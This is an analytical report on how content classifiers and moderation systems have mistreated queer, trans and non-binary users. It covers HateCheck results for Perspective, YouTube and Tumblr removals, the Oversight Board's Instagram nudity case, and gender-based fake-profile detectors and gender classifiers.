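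From this they made 29 functional tests, each a set of short English sentences that checks one ability. Eighteen of the tests use hateful sentences, such as threats and misspelled abuse. The other 11 use harmless sentences that look like hate, such as those with reclaimed slurs. The team made most of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators judged every sentence. The team dropped any sentence that fewer than four of them labeled as intended, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

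The team ran the sentences through four classifiers. Two were commercial products, Perspective (as of December 2020) and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective, they used the "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than general toxicity is, and counted anything above 50% as hateful. The other two were copies of Google's language model BERT that the researchers had trained further on collections of labelled tweets. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classifier judged correctly.

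| Type of sentence | Perspective | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 89.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 48.2 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 86.6 |
| Hate using a slur | 66.0 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | 28.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| Counter-speech quoting hate (harmless) | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 79.8 |
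| Counter-speech referring to hate (harmless) | 18.4 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 79.4 |
| Neutral mention of a group (harmless) | 84.1 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| Praise for a group (harmless) | 54.0 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 100.0 |

SiftNinja's high marks on harmless sentences mean little, because it let nearly everything through, including 91% of the hate.

Perspective was the best of the four systems overall, and its 84% accuracy on neutral mentions is consistent with Jigsaw's repairs having worked. A sentence like "I live with two gay people" would usually have passed by then. Perspective got only 54% right on sentences praising a group, such as "I love immigrants", most likely because strong feeling next to a group's name resembled abuse. The BERT models had no such repairs and did worse on neutral mentions, but they were also trained on different data, so the comparison only suggests that the repairs helped.

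Perspective correctly classified 23 of 81 sentences containing reclaimed slurs. It was wrong on all 32 that used "fag" or "faggot" and all 19 that used a reclaimed form of the n-word, but right on 11 of the 15 with "bitch" and 12 of the 15 with "queer". It may have done better on "queer" than on the other anti-gay slurs because "queer" was one of the identity terms Jigsaw had worked on, or because the word has many neutral uses for a classifier to learn from. However, 15 sentences with "queer" is a small sample.

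Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs slightly more often than hateful ones, 72% against 66%. The two tests use different sets of slurs, so this doesn't prove that Perspective was more likely to flag a slur when it was reclaimed, but it does suggest that the score depended much more on which slur a sentence contained than on who was using it and how. Researchers have since tested large language models on reclaimed slurs too.

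Perspective did even worse on counter-speech. In HateCheck, it flagged as hateful more than four in five sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it, such as one calling a remark like "trans people are scum" deeply hurtful. It correctly classified only 3.8% of sentences that negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

Perspective flagged about half of HateCheck's harmless sentences, but these were written to resemble hate, and most real posts don't. The hate in HateCheck is also mostly blunt, which helps explain why Hartmann and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with subtler sentences in 2024. In their test, Perspective missed three-quarters of the hate and flagged hardly any harmless sentences. The threshold and the version of the model may also have contributed. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks that particular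 weakness.

#### Trans and gay people compared with other groups

Because the templates differ only in the group they name, HateCheck can also show whether a classifier is less accurate for some groups than for others. One of the two BERT models correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women, compared with about 70% for the other groups. The other model was right on only 37% of the sentences about disabled people. For trans and gay people, both models were right 69% to 74% of the time, about as often as for any group.

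Perspective's accuracy was similar for all seven groups, ranging from 79.6% to 80.8%, and was 80.8% for both trans and gay people. The test didn't show that Perspective was worse for them than for other groups. It could have missed a difference, though, because accuracy combines wrongful flags and missed hate speech. Twenty extra wrongful flags on sentences about gay people would leave the figure unchanged if Perspective also missed twenty fewer hateful ones.

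HateCheck's seven groups do not include non-binary or bisexual people. A classifier could miss every attack on non-binary people and still get a perfect score. Dixon's templates did include "nonbinary", but only in simple sentences used to test Jigsaw's own models. Auditors were still reusing HateCheck in 2025 and 2026, so the gap persisted.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the test to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples. That was a sensible choice for a test meant to be comparable across languages, but a company could run the whole suite without learning how its classifier handles insults that queer people have reclaimed in, say, Spanish.

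### The end of Perspective

Perspective became widely used despite its early problems, and VentureBeat reported that it was processing 500 million requests a day. Researchers also adopted it as a standard measure of toxicity, including for filtering language models' training text and checking their output. Any remaining tendency to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences about gay people could therefore affect systems unrelated to comment sections.

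Jigsaw is now closing Perspective, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The company stopped taking new requests for access after February and is not offering help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced, that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and that it wants to work on other problems. It does not mention bias or false positives as reasons.

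As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw has retrained the model since Dixon, Dias Oliva and Röttger tested it, sometimes without announcing the change. Scores from 2017 and 2020 therefore came from different versions under the same name. After New Year, nobody outside the company will be able to submit text to Perspective, so anyone checking whether it ever scored "I am a gay man" fairly will have to rely on scores that researchers saved.

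## 2017–2024: Queer and trans posts removed as sexual content

Toxicity classifiers are designed to detect hostile language, but platforms also hide or remove posts that look sexual, under rules on nudity, adult content and the sale of sex. Queer and trans users have often lost posts under these rules, even when their words were clearly not hateful.

### YouTube's Restricted Mode

Restricted Mode is an optional YouTube setting that hides videos about sex, drugs, war, crime and other mature topics. In March 2017 LGBTQ+ creators noticed that it was hiding videos with nothing sexual in them. The law professor Ari Ezra Waldman cites one called "I Am Transgender" in *Disorderly Content* (2022).

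YouTube apologised. In April Johanna Wright, a vice president at the company, announced that engineers had fixed a fault in the filter, making 12 million more videos visible in Restricted Mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content. If "hundreds of thousands" meant 300,000, that was 2.5% of the total, so most of the wrongly hidden videos had nothing to do with LGBTQ+ people. The fault could still have hidden a larger share of LGBTQ+ videos than of other videos, but YouTube didn't say what share of all LGBTQ+ videos the filter had hidden.

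Hiding a video does less harm than deleting it, because most viewers never turn the setting on. But schools and libraries can turn it on for everyone who uses their computers, including the gay teenagers these creators hoped to reach.

In August 2019, a group of LGBT creators sued Google and YouTube in *Divino v. Google*. MediaPost's *Judge Sides With YouTube In 'Censorship' Suit By LGBT Content Creators* reported that they accused YouTube of censoring them by withholding adverts from their videos, age-restricting the videos and hiding them in Restricted Mode. According to Top Class Actions, Google replied that it had acted in good faith to address their concerns.

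The creators tried several legal routes, and the judge, Virginia DeMarchi, closed each one:

- **Free speech.** The First Amendment restrains the government, and YouTube is a private company.
- **The California constitution.** An older line of cases protects speech in some privately owned places, such as shopping centres. Goldman (2022), in *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube’s Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation*, quotes the judge's answer that no court had extended those cases to the internet.
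- **False advertising.** The creators said YouTube had misdescribed its moderation. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains that an appeals court had already ruled that such statements are not commercial advertising. That ruling came in a suit by Prager University, a conservative group whose videos Restricted Mode had also hidden.
- **State discrimination law.** Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many lawsuits over what users post and how the services moderate it, shielded Google. As Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube* reported, the judge kept to this view when the creators asked her to reconsider in light of a newer appeals ruling.

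The creators kept amending their complaint, and the case ended in 2023 (Goldman, 2023, *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube*). On a motion to dismiss, a court decides only whether the facts alleged in a complaint, if true, would break the law. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether YouTube had treated LGBTQ+ videos worse than others.

### Tumblr's adult content ban

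Tumblr, a blogging site, had long allowed nudity, and many trans people used it to document their transitions. In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr from its app store after images of child sexual abuse got past the site's filters. The next month Tumblr banned adult content, which it defined as depictions of sex acts and real-life images of genitals or "female-presenting nipples", with exceptions such as breastfeeding and gender-affirming surgery.

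Tumblr enforced the ban largely with an image classifier, which soon became notorious for its mistakes. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) includes several examples from a survey. One trans user said Tumblr had removed a shirtless selfie in which their chest was taped to look flat, which they understood the rules to allow. Another said it had removed a post about being gay as "adult content".

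New York City's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's anti-discrimination law, began looking into the ban soon after it took effect. In a settlement made public in February 2022, Tumblr, by then under new ownership, agreed to revise its appeals process, train its moderators, review thousands of old cases and hire an expert to look for bias in its moderation software. The settlement secured changes that the YouTube creators never won in court, though it was not a finding that Tumblr had discriminated. In November 2022, Tumblr began to allow nudity again, but not explicit sex.

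### Who reports losing posts, and over what

Haimson's team surveyed 909 US adults from an online panel in autumn 2020 to find out which groups lose posts most often. They asked participants whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". They recruited extra trans, non-binary, LGBTQ, conservative and non-white participants because a random sample would have contained too few trans people to compare.

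| | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Trans | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender (not trans or non-binary) | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | no significant difference | 16% |
| White | | 10% |

The team then used a regression to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant, including age, race, income, education and politics. The results are ratios of odds, where the odds are the number of people who lost content divided by the number who didn't. The raw odds were 0.85 for trans participants (46 to 54) and 0.35 for cisgender participants (26 to 74), a ratio of about 2.4. In the model, the ratio for being trans was 3.2, with a plausible range from 2.1 to 5.1. The ratio for conservatives compared with moderates was 1.8, and the bottom of its range was barely above 1, which would mean no difference.

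Being lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer made no clear difference once the model accounted for being trans (ratio 1.2, range 0.8 to 1.7), so the survey is evidence about trans people and not about LGBTQ+ people in general. Non-binary participants were less likely than others to have lost an account. Trans men and women had about four times the odds of losing one, but for people who were both trans and non-binary, the model multiplies that by 0.35, giving about 1.4 times the odds. This last figure is uncertain because few participants had lost an account.

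The team next asked people who had had something removed to describe it, and analysed the 207 answers from trans, Black and conservative participants. The table shows how many people in each group described each kind of removal. Some people belonged to more than one group.

| What the platform removed | Trans (66) | Conservative (70) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adult" content that followed the rules | 14 | 2 | 8 |
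| Adult content that broke the rules | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Clearly false information | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| A slur the author used for themselves | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Among trans participants, the most common of these removals involved content wrongly classed as adult. One had shared a link to an educational blog about genital surgery. Another reported that a platform had removed videos of their cats playing with feathers as "inappropriate sexual content". Reclaimed slurs rarely came up, but ten trans participants had lost posts like "Men are trash" under rules on hate. One of them had written that post about being sexually assaulted.

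Haimson and colleagues argue that trans people and conservatives have different complaints about removals, although a simple count would make them look the same. Conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, such as one that said "I hate LGBT", while trans and Black participants more often lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. A platform can reduce wrongful flags of trans people's posts by enforcing its existing rules better, but that would not help someone who objects to the rules themselves.

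A conservative could rightly object that this takes the platforms' rules as the standard, when conservatives dispute the rules themselves. Some queer critics make the same objection about nudity rules.

The numbers also depend on what participants remembered and chose to report. The researchers could not see the removed posts, so they judged whether a post had broken the rules from the participant's description, and participants had a reason to describe their own posts favorably. Conservatives had the same reason, though, and many of them still described clear violations. The question covered only removals that participants disagreed with, so a group that distrusts platforms may report more of them. Some participants confused removals by the company with removals by volunteer forum moderators. The researchers, who disclosed that they are all politically liberal, sorted the answers by hand.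 The model didn't include how much people post. If trans participants posted twice as much as others, they would lose about twice as many posts at the same error rate. These limitations don't eliminate the 20-point gap between trans and cisgender participants, but the gap can't be read as a false-positive rate.

A survey by Salty, a magazine with a largely queer readership, is much weaker evidence. Autostraddle's *Online Censorship Disproportionately Impacts Queer Accounts* explains that in 2019 Salty surveyed its own Instagram followers and newsletter subscribers after many of them had complained of censorship. It lacked the money for a funded study. People with complaints were the most likely to answer, and there was no comparison group, so the survey can't show that queer people fared worse than anyone else. It did collect testimonies that few others were gathering then, including one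 from a trans user who had lost access for days over "female nipples". Salty also had a documented case of its own, in which Instagram rejected its adverts showing fully clothed queer people on the grounds that they promoted escort services.

### Two Instagram posts

The best-documented removals concern two posts on an Instagram account shared by a US couple, both trans and non-binary. The couple appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations don't. According to the Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), both captions discussed trans healthcare, said that one partner would soon have top surgery (which creates a flatter chest), and linked to a fundraiser for the cost.

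In the photo from 2021, both were bare-chested with flesh-coloured tape over their nipples. Instagram's software first rated the post as unlikely to break the rules and closed the case. Three users then reported it for pornography and self-harm, and human moderators found nothing wrong. After a fourth report, another moderator removed it.

In the 2022 photo, one partner was clothed and the other covered their nipples with their hands. The software flagged the post twice, and each time a human reviewer cleared it. Two users reported it, and the system closed both reports without a review. Then the software flagged it a third time, and a reviewer took it down.

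In both cases most of the people who looked at the post had approved it. Repeated reports make wrongful removal more likely, because a post that is kept can be reported again until one reviewer removes it. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly removing such a photo, the chance of removal would be 34% after four reviews (1 − 0.9⁴). The Board reached the same conclusion and warned that malicious users can exploit repeated reporting, much as RealNamePolice had exploited Facebook's name reports in 2014.

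The couple appealed to Meta, and its reviewers left both removals in place. Once the Board took up the cases, Meta called the removals "enforcement errors" and restored the posts.

The official reason for both removals was sexual solicitation, meaning an offer or request for sex. Meta's public rule requires both an implicit offer or request and something sexually suggestive. Meta's internal guidance for moderators was much broader. It counted a link to a social media profile or a subscription site as an offer, and the Board read it as covering fundraising links too. Its list of suggestive poses included bare "female breasts" covered by hands or objects. A moderator who took the couple for women and followed this guidance literally would have found both conditions met.

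Covering their nipples kept the couple's photos within the rule on nudity but made the pose "suggestive" under the rule on solicitation. Meta admitted to the Board that its guidance could lead to such mistakes, and gave the example of a model in a suggestive pose who tags the photographer to give credit. It couldn't explain why its reviewers had acted as they did in these two cases.

### Why the rule on nipples didn't fit

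Nudity classifiers had flagged the 2022 photo at least twice, so the Board also examined the nudity rule. Instagram banned "uncovered female nipples", with exceptions such as breastfeeding, birth, protest and surgery. To apply the ban, a moderator had to decide the sex of the person in the photo, then their gender identity, then whether an exception applied.

Meta's unpublished instructions told moderators to allow images of nipples in an "explicitly" non-binary, gender-neutral or female-to-male context, whatever the size or shape of the breast. Moderators were to remove images showing the nipples of a trans woman who had had breast surgery, unless there was scarring over the nipple. If the context was unclear and the person looked female, they were to "default to female". For mastectomies, they were to count a scar as present even if they couldn't see it.

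The same photo could therefore be allowed from a non-binary person and banned from a cisgender woman. The two cases differ only in a caption, a hashtag or a profile, so a classifier that scores only the image can't apply such a rule correctly, however well it is trained. A human reviewer can read the caption, but has to guess a stranger's sex and gender in seconds. Meta agreed that the couple's photos would have been within its rules even with their nipples showing, because the captions made the context clear.

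The Board looked for signs that the problem went beyond one couple. According to Meta's figures for April to June 2022, Instagram restored 21% of the nudity removals that users appealed. This rate can't be applied to all removals, because people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal. The Board also cited Haimson's survey, two reports by Salty, and a study by Witt, Suzor and Huggins in which up to 22% of the removed images of women's bodies seemed to be false positives. It disclosed that one of its members had co-written one of the studies. The Board treated these sources together as showing that errors disproportionately affect women and LGBTQI+ people, but Salty's 2019 survey can't support that claim.

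### What the public, the Board and Meta wanted

The Board received 130 public comments and published 84. *Misgendered During Moderation* (Mayworm, Albert and Haimson, 2024) analysed 83 of those, leaving out one that two of the researchers had submitted. In 27, the commenter said they were trans or spoke for a trans advocacy group, and another 42 seemed to come from trans experience. Five were hostile to trans people. The commenters chose to write in and were mostly from North America, so their comments can't be used to estimate how common wrongful removals are, but they do show where people on the same side disagreed.

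Nearly all of them thought the rules imposed a male/female view of bodies. One asked how Meta could tell a "female breast" from the breast of someone of another gender when many profiles don't state a gender. Others described harm from the errors. ACON, an Australian HIV organisation, wrote that Meta had flagged its prevention messages as solicitation and that it now chose its words to get past moderation rather than to reach its audience.

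They disagreed about what Meta should do. Some wanted neutral wording, such as "developed breast tissue" in place of "female breasts". Others wanted Meta to treat all chests alike, by allowing them all or banning them all. A third group wanted clearer definitions and examples for moderators. Neutral wording would end the insult of calling a non-binary person's chest "female", but it would not restore many posts. If Meta banned developed breast tissue without exceptions, it could remove photos that it currently allows.

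The Board was divided as well. Some members wanted a nudity rule that ignored sex and gender. Some agreed in principle but doubted that Meta could deal with intimate images shared without consent unless the rule took account of sex. Others thought human rights law allowed the distinction and that dropping it might cause harm. They settled on three recommendations:

1. Meta should set clear criteria for nudity that don't discriminate by sex or gender, after studying the effects on human rights.
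2. It should explain publicly what counts as an offer of sex and as a suggestive pose.
3. It should bring its instructions to moderators into line with the public rule on solicitation.

Meta responded to all three recommendations on 17 March 2023, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations* list. It labelled each "Implementing in Part", which it defines as agreeing with the overall aim and having done or planning to do related work. Meta now marks all three as complete, but the list doesn't describe the changes. Xtra, an LGBTQ+ magazine, later wrote of "minor modifications".

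Meta still treated bare chests differently by sex after the decision. In 2025 the Board asked it to publish an exception for photos of bare-chested Indigenous women, which wouldn't be needed if the rule treated all chests alike. Complaints about sexual content rules also continued, and some came up again in the 2025 and 2026 disputes over hidden hashtags and suspended accounts.

### Are these mistakes?

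The companies' strongest argument is that they can restore a photo they wrongly removed, but can't recall an intimate photo that strangers have copied. Meta told the Board that it considers whether the person in a nude image consented to its being taken and shared, and whether they might be a minor. Moderators usually can't tell either from the picture. The Board itself cited surveys in which women made up 90% of the people whose intimate images were shared without consent, which is a reason other than prudishness to treat women's nudity more strictly.

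Platforms also face outside pressure when they set these rules. Griffin lists app stores that ban pornography, advertisers who want "family-friendly" surroundings, and FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 US law that made platforms more liable for content related to sex trafficking and sex work. German youth-protection law imposes further requirements. Tumblr's removal from Apple's store shows how quickly such pressure can take effect. Moderators also have to apply the rules to enormous numbers of posts, and "no female nipples" is easier to teach than "no nipples shown in a sexual way". Meta said that ideas about nudity differ too widely between cultures for it to enforce a standard based on public morals.

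The Board accepted most of these aims but thought they didn't require a blanket ban. Meta already had separate rules against intimate images shared without consent and against child exploitation, and it could use warning screens and age limits for the rest. This argument is good for a photo like the couple's, where the people pictured are plainly the ones posting. It is weaker for anonymous images, because moderators often can't enforce a consent rule until a victim finds the picture and reports it, while they can enforce a nudity ban without a report.

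Writing before the Board's decision, Waldman argues that the removals are the natural result of rules doing what their makers designed them to do, rather than mistakes, though he doesn't claim that anyone set out to target queer people. He notes that platforms usually apologise for each removal that reaches the press and blame a faulty algorithm, and that scholars then also study the mistakes. He compares the removals to American policing from the 1930s to the 1960s, when officers used vague offences such as "disorderly conduct" and "lewdness" to arrest gay people and close the bars that served them. In both cases, he argues, the rules are vague, the enforcers lack expertise in sexuality, hostile members of the public can trigger enforcement, and the accused get little chance to defend themselves. As a result, a queer person's body or relationship counts as sexual where a straight person's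 would not.

He warns against overstating the comparison, reasonably, since deleting a photo is less serious than arresting someone. The theory fits the couple's case much better than the cases involving cat videos, which were simply errors. Most of the 12 million videos that Restricted Mode hid also seem to have been hidden by mistake. Meta called the removal of the couple's photos an enforcement error, but the moderators seem to have followed their written guidance too closely. More accurate software or more careful staff would not have prevented the removal without a change to the guidance.

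Waldman argues that the men and women police arrested in bars could sometimes persuade a judge to restrain the police, but that queer people online have no comparable way to challenge a platform. Divino v. Google supports his point, at least for private lawsuits in the US. Tumblr's settlement is a partial exception, reached because a city agency with its own legal powers took up the complaint.

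## 2018–2024: Software that infers gender and looks for fake profiles

Meta's nudity rule required moderators to guess a stranger's gender from a photo. Software can make the same kind of guess from a face, a name or a piece of writing, and a few researchers have proposed using such guesses to find fake accounts. They reason that a profile's owner may be lying if the name suggests a woman and the other details suggest a man.

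The claim that verification systems treat non-binary people as fake rests mainly on this reasoning. Facebook did treat drag performers and trans users that way in 2014, but people made most of the reports and decisions. For software to do the same, a detector would have to count a gender mismatch as suspicious, and a platform would have to act on the result. Researchers have published detectors of this kind, but their papers don't show any platform using one.

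### Gender as a test of honesty

In *Deception detection in Twitter*, Alowibdi, Buy and colleagues (2015) defined deception as giving false information about one's gender or location for any reason, although they knew that many people do so for safety. *Social Media Identity Deception Detection*, a survey of the field by Alharbi, Dong and colleagues (2021), lists accounts with a false gender as a minor type of fake profile.

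Alowibdi's team collected Twitter profiles that linked to a Facebook page stating the owner's gender. They kept 174,600, half of them men's and half women's according to Facebook. They then measured how well three features of the Twitter profile predicted the Facebook gender. First names were right 82% of the time, usernames 70% and the colours of the page 75%. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so each feature's weight was the number of points by which it beat 50: 32, 20 and 25. The index combines them:

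m = (32 × name + 20 × username + 25 × colours) ÷ 77

Each feature gets a value from 0 to 1, based on the share of men among the users who have it. The name "Mary", for example, has a value close to 0. A profile typical of women therefore has an index near 0, and one typical of men has an index near 1.

The team sorted the profiles into five bands. Nearly 63% fell in the neutral band, between 0.311 and 0.689. Profiles between 0.123 and 0.311 were "weakly trending female", and those below 0.123 were "strongly trending female". The two male bands began at 0.689 and 0.877.

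Alharbi and colleagues' description of the method stops here, which could leave the impression that mixed signals are enough to make a profile suspicious. The original method flags a profile only if its band contradicts the gender on Facebook. It labels the profile "potentially deceptive" if the band is weak and "likely deceptive" if the band is strong.

Robin, an invented user, is non-binary and knits. Robin grew up as a boy and chose "male" on Facebook years ago because the form offered only two options. Later, Robin starts using the name Rose on Twitter, first in the profile and then also in the username, while the page stays lilac.

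| Robin's Twitter profile | Name | Username | Colours | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, robin_knits | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.38 | Neutral, no flag |
| Rose, robin_knits | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 | "Potentially deceptive" |
| Rose, rose_knits | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.09 | "Likely deceptive" |

In the first row, the Twitter signals disagree and the method doesn't flag Robin. It flags Robin only when those signals agree with one another and contradict an old record. The method is therefore more likely to flag someone who changes their name than someone whose profile has always been ambiguous, and it would flag a trans woman who hasn't updated Facebook for the same reason. If Robin changed the Facebook entry to a non-binary option, the method would have nothing to compare the index with, because the team's dataset contained only men and women.

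### What the flags were worth

The method flagged 6,456 profiles as potentially deceptive and 77 as likely deceptive, just under 4% of the total. The team checked some by hand and judged that 33 of the 77 likely cases belonged to someone of the other gender. Of 321 potential cases, they confirmed 28, or 8.7%, while another 63 had disappeared or belonged to groups of people. Five reviewers who didn't know the gender given on Facebook later looked at 400 potential cases and confirmed 11% to 12% on average. Roughly nine in ten of the potential cases checked were therefore unconfirmed, which is poor precision if a company meant to act on them, though the team proposed flagging profiles for further investigation, not deletion.

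These checks can't reveal the errors that matter most to trans and non-binary people. The reviewers looked at names, colours, self-descriptions, photos and tweets, then chose between male, female, several people of different genders, and unclear. They had no option for one non-binary person. If Facebook listed the owner as male and the reviewers saw a woman, the team counted the profile as a confirmed deception, even if the owner was a trans woman whose Facebook entry was outdated.

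The team also treated changed names as evidence of deception. By September 2014, about seven months after they had collected the data, 1,860 of the potentially deceptive profiles showed a new first name. In 890 cases the new name wasn't a short form or nickname of the old one, and the paper concludes that one of the two "must have been incorrect". People who transition often change their names this way, and neither name was a lie when they used it. The paper gives no figure for name changes among profiles the method hadn't flagged, so readers can't tell whether 1,860 was unusual.

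Alharbi and colleagues point out that users can invent names and choose colours to misrepresent their gender, and that a colour that suggests a woman in one country may suggest a man in another. A careful impostor will make the name, page and Facebook entry agree, so the method will pass that account but flag Robin's.

### Comparing the face with the name

Van der Walt, Eloff and Grobler (2018), in *Cyber-security*, had serious reasons for trying to detect deceptive accounts. They cited a South African case in which two people used false identities on Facebook to lure women, whom they raped and killed. They were also worried about adults who pose as someone else to reach children. Such adults may well lie about their gender.

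The researchers' detector compared the gender that image software assigned to the profile photo with the gender that a database assigned to the name. It also used many other features, including age, location and username length. The researchers tested it on 154,517 existing Twitter accounts, found by searching for words like "homework" and then tracing those users' connections. They couldn't find confirmed deceivers, so they made up more than 15,000 deceptive accounts and added them.

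On this mixture, the added features raised the best model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fakes caught, from 33% with Twitter's basic account data to 86%. But the gender comparison contributed little, scoring 18 in the best model on a scale where the most useful feature, age, scored 100. The researchers called gender a poor indicator and suggested that many Twitter photos don't show the account's owner.

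Gender mismatches did little to help detect the fake accounts, even though the researchers had made every invented account deceptive about gender as well as name, image, location and age. A platform that used this feature would gain little and would risk flagging honest people whose names and faces don't match in the expected way. The test doesn't show how many honest people would be affected, because it labelled all the existing accounts trustworthy without checking them and didn't record which of their owners were trans or non-binary.

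### Two genders in the research, two in the software

Both detectors assume that gender has two values and can be inferred from a name or face. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined how common such assumptions were in research on automatic gender recognition, software that guesses a person's gender, usually from a face. Keyes, who is trans, searched seven leading publication venues and found 58 papers from 1995 to 2017, nearly all from the last ten years of that period. Keyes checked whether each paper treated gender as binary (only men and women), immutable (fixed for life) and physiological (visible in the body).

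Vice reported Keyes's findings that researchers used a binary model of gender more than 90% of the time and treated gender as immutable more than 70% of the time. In papers specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physical more than 80% of the time. Keyes also looked at 12 papers that used the technology to study other things, such as behaviour on social media, and found no discussion of these problems.

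The assumption that gender never changes matters most for detecting fake profiles. Under this assumption, an account that changes from "male" to "female" must contain a mistake or a lie, which is how Alowibdi's team interpreted the changed names. Keyes's review covers assumptions in published research, but a company could build a product on different ones.

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested four companies' services on 2,450 Instagram photos whose owners had tagged them with a gender, 350 for each of seven hashtags. Such software finds the face in a picture, adjusts its size and lighting, measures its features and assigns it to the category whose training photos it most resembles. The table shows the percentage of photos under each hashtag that each service classified correctly. The figures for the first four hashtags come from *Fairness Through Feedback*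 (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025), and the last column comes from CU Boulder's account, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Clarifai | 95.1 | 98.3 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 0 |
| IBM | 98.6 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 71.4 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 99.4 | 87.1 | 72.8 | 0 |
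| Average | 98.3 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 0 |

The services could answer only "male" or "female", so they could never correctly classify a photo of an agender person (someone with no gender) or a non-binary person. Better training data could raise the 70.5% for trans men but not the zeros.

Averaged over four gender-classification services, the error rate was about 13% for trans women and 30% for trans men, several times higher than the rates for the other men and women. CU Boulder's summary gives an error rate of more than a third for transgender people, but only Amazon's service was wrong that often, and only for trans men (38%). The trans rates cover only people who publicly tagged their photos as trans. A trans woman who posted under #woman without mentioning being trans would be counted among the other women. The services may also have changed in the seven years since they were tested.

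Hair may explain some of the errors. Scheuerman, a man with long hair, submitted a photo of himself, and half of the services classified him as female. He and Brubaker want companies to stop classifying gender and instead describe what is in the picture, such as "long hair" or "make-up".

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the gender that software infers for them, as they would correct a stranger who called them "sir". This would work well for advertising or recommendations, where a false correction does little harm. It would work less well in a fraud check, because the company is checking whether the person is telling the truth, and an impostor could also submit a correction.

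An identity check can match a selfie to a photo on file without classifying gender, so the failures in the table don't mean that the software will fail to recognise a trans or non-binary person's face. They would matter if a company added gender classification to the check, but Scheuerman's team tested the classifiers on their own, not as part of an identity check.

### Guessing gender from text

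Other tools guess an author's gender from their writing. In *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023) tested three of them (uClassify, Readable and Hacker Factor's Gender Guesser) on 660,000 Reddit comments and 2.05 million Tumblr posts. None of the tools could label an author non-binary.

Even on writing by men and women, the tools were right only about half the time. Readable was right 47.8% of the time on Reddit and 41.6% on Tumblr, although it advertised 70%. The tools mostly labelled non-binary authors "female". The researchers think this reflects the stereotype that non-binary people are effeminate, but there is a simpler explanation for at least one tool. uClassify could answer only "male" or "female" and got only 13.4% of men's Reddit comments right, so it labelled about 87% of men's comments female too.

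The team then trained a version of the language model BERT with three labels, including non-binary. In the most realistic test, it was right 77% of the time overall and 90% of the time for non-binary authors. That suggests the two-gender limit is a choice rather than a technical necessity. But the researchers labelled most of the Reddit comments by the forum they came from, assuming that only non-binary people post in non-binary forums. The model could therefore do well by spotting conversations about pronouns, whoever wrote them, and might misclassify a non-binary person writing about football. A tool that could reliably identify non-binary authors would also help people who wanted to harass them.

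Genderify, a commercial service that inferred gender from a name, username or email address, launched in July 2020. It closed within days, after people posted examples of its stereotyped guesses.

### Which real people look fake to others

Platforms also ask people to judge whether a profile is genuine. In *It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, Mink, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed 695 Americans a series of LinkedIn profiles and asked whether a computer had generated each one. All the profiles were real, but participants judged 40.8% of them artificial.

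That share is not an estimate of how often moderators make mistakes, because the researchers deliberately encouraged suspicion by explaining deepfakes (realistic images or text made by AI) beforehand and including no fakes. Also, only 18% of the participants had any experience as moderators. The differences between groups are more informative. Some participants saw only the photo and name, some only the "about" text, and some all of it.

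| Profile owner | Photo and name | Text only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 28.4% | 44.3% | 36.3% |
| Black men | 34.3% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| White women | 41.9% | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| White men | 43.6% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

When participants had only a photo and a name, they were much less likely to call a Black woman's profile artificial than a white person's. They also judged 33.1% of profiles of people of their own race and gender artificial, compared with 38.4% of other profiles. When they had only text, these differences nearly disappeared.

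When asked for their reasons, many participants cited race and gender stereotypes and their ideas of how real people behave. Someone who judges profiles by what is typical may distrust unusual ones, which could well include those of non-binary people. But Mink and colleagues analysed only profiles of women and men, so their figures can't show whether this happens.

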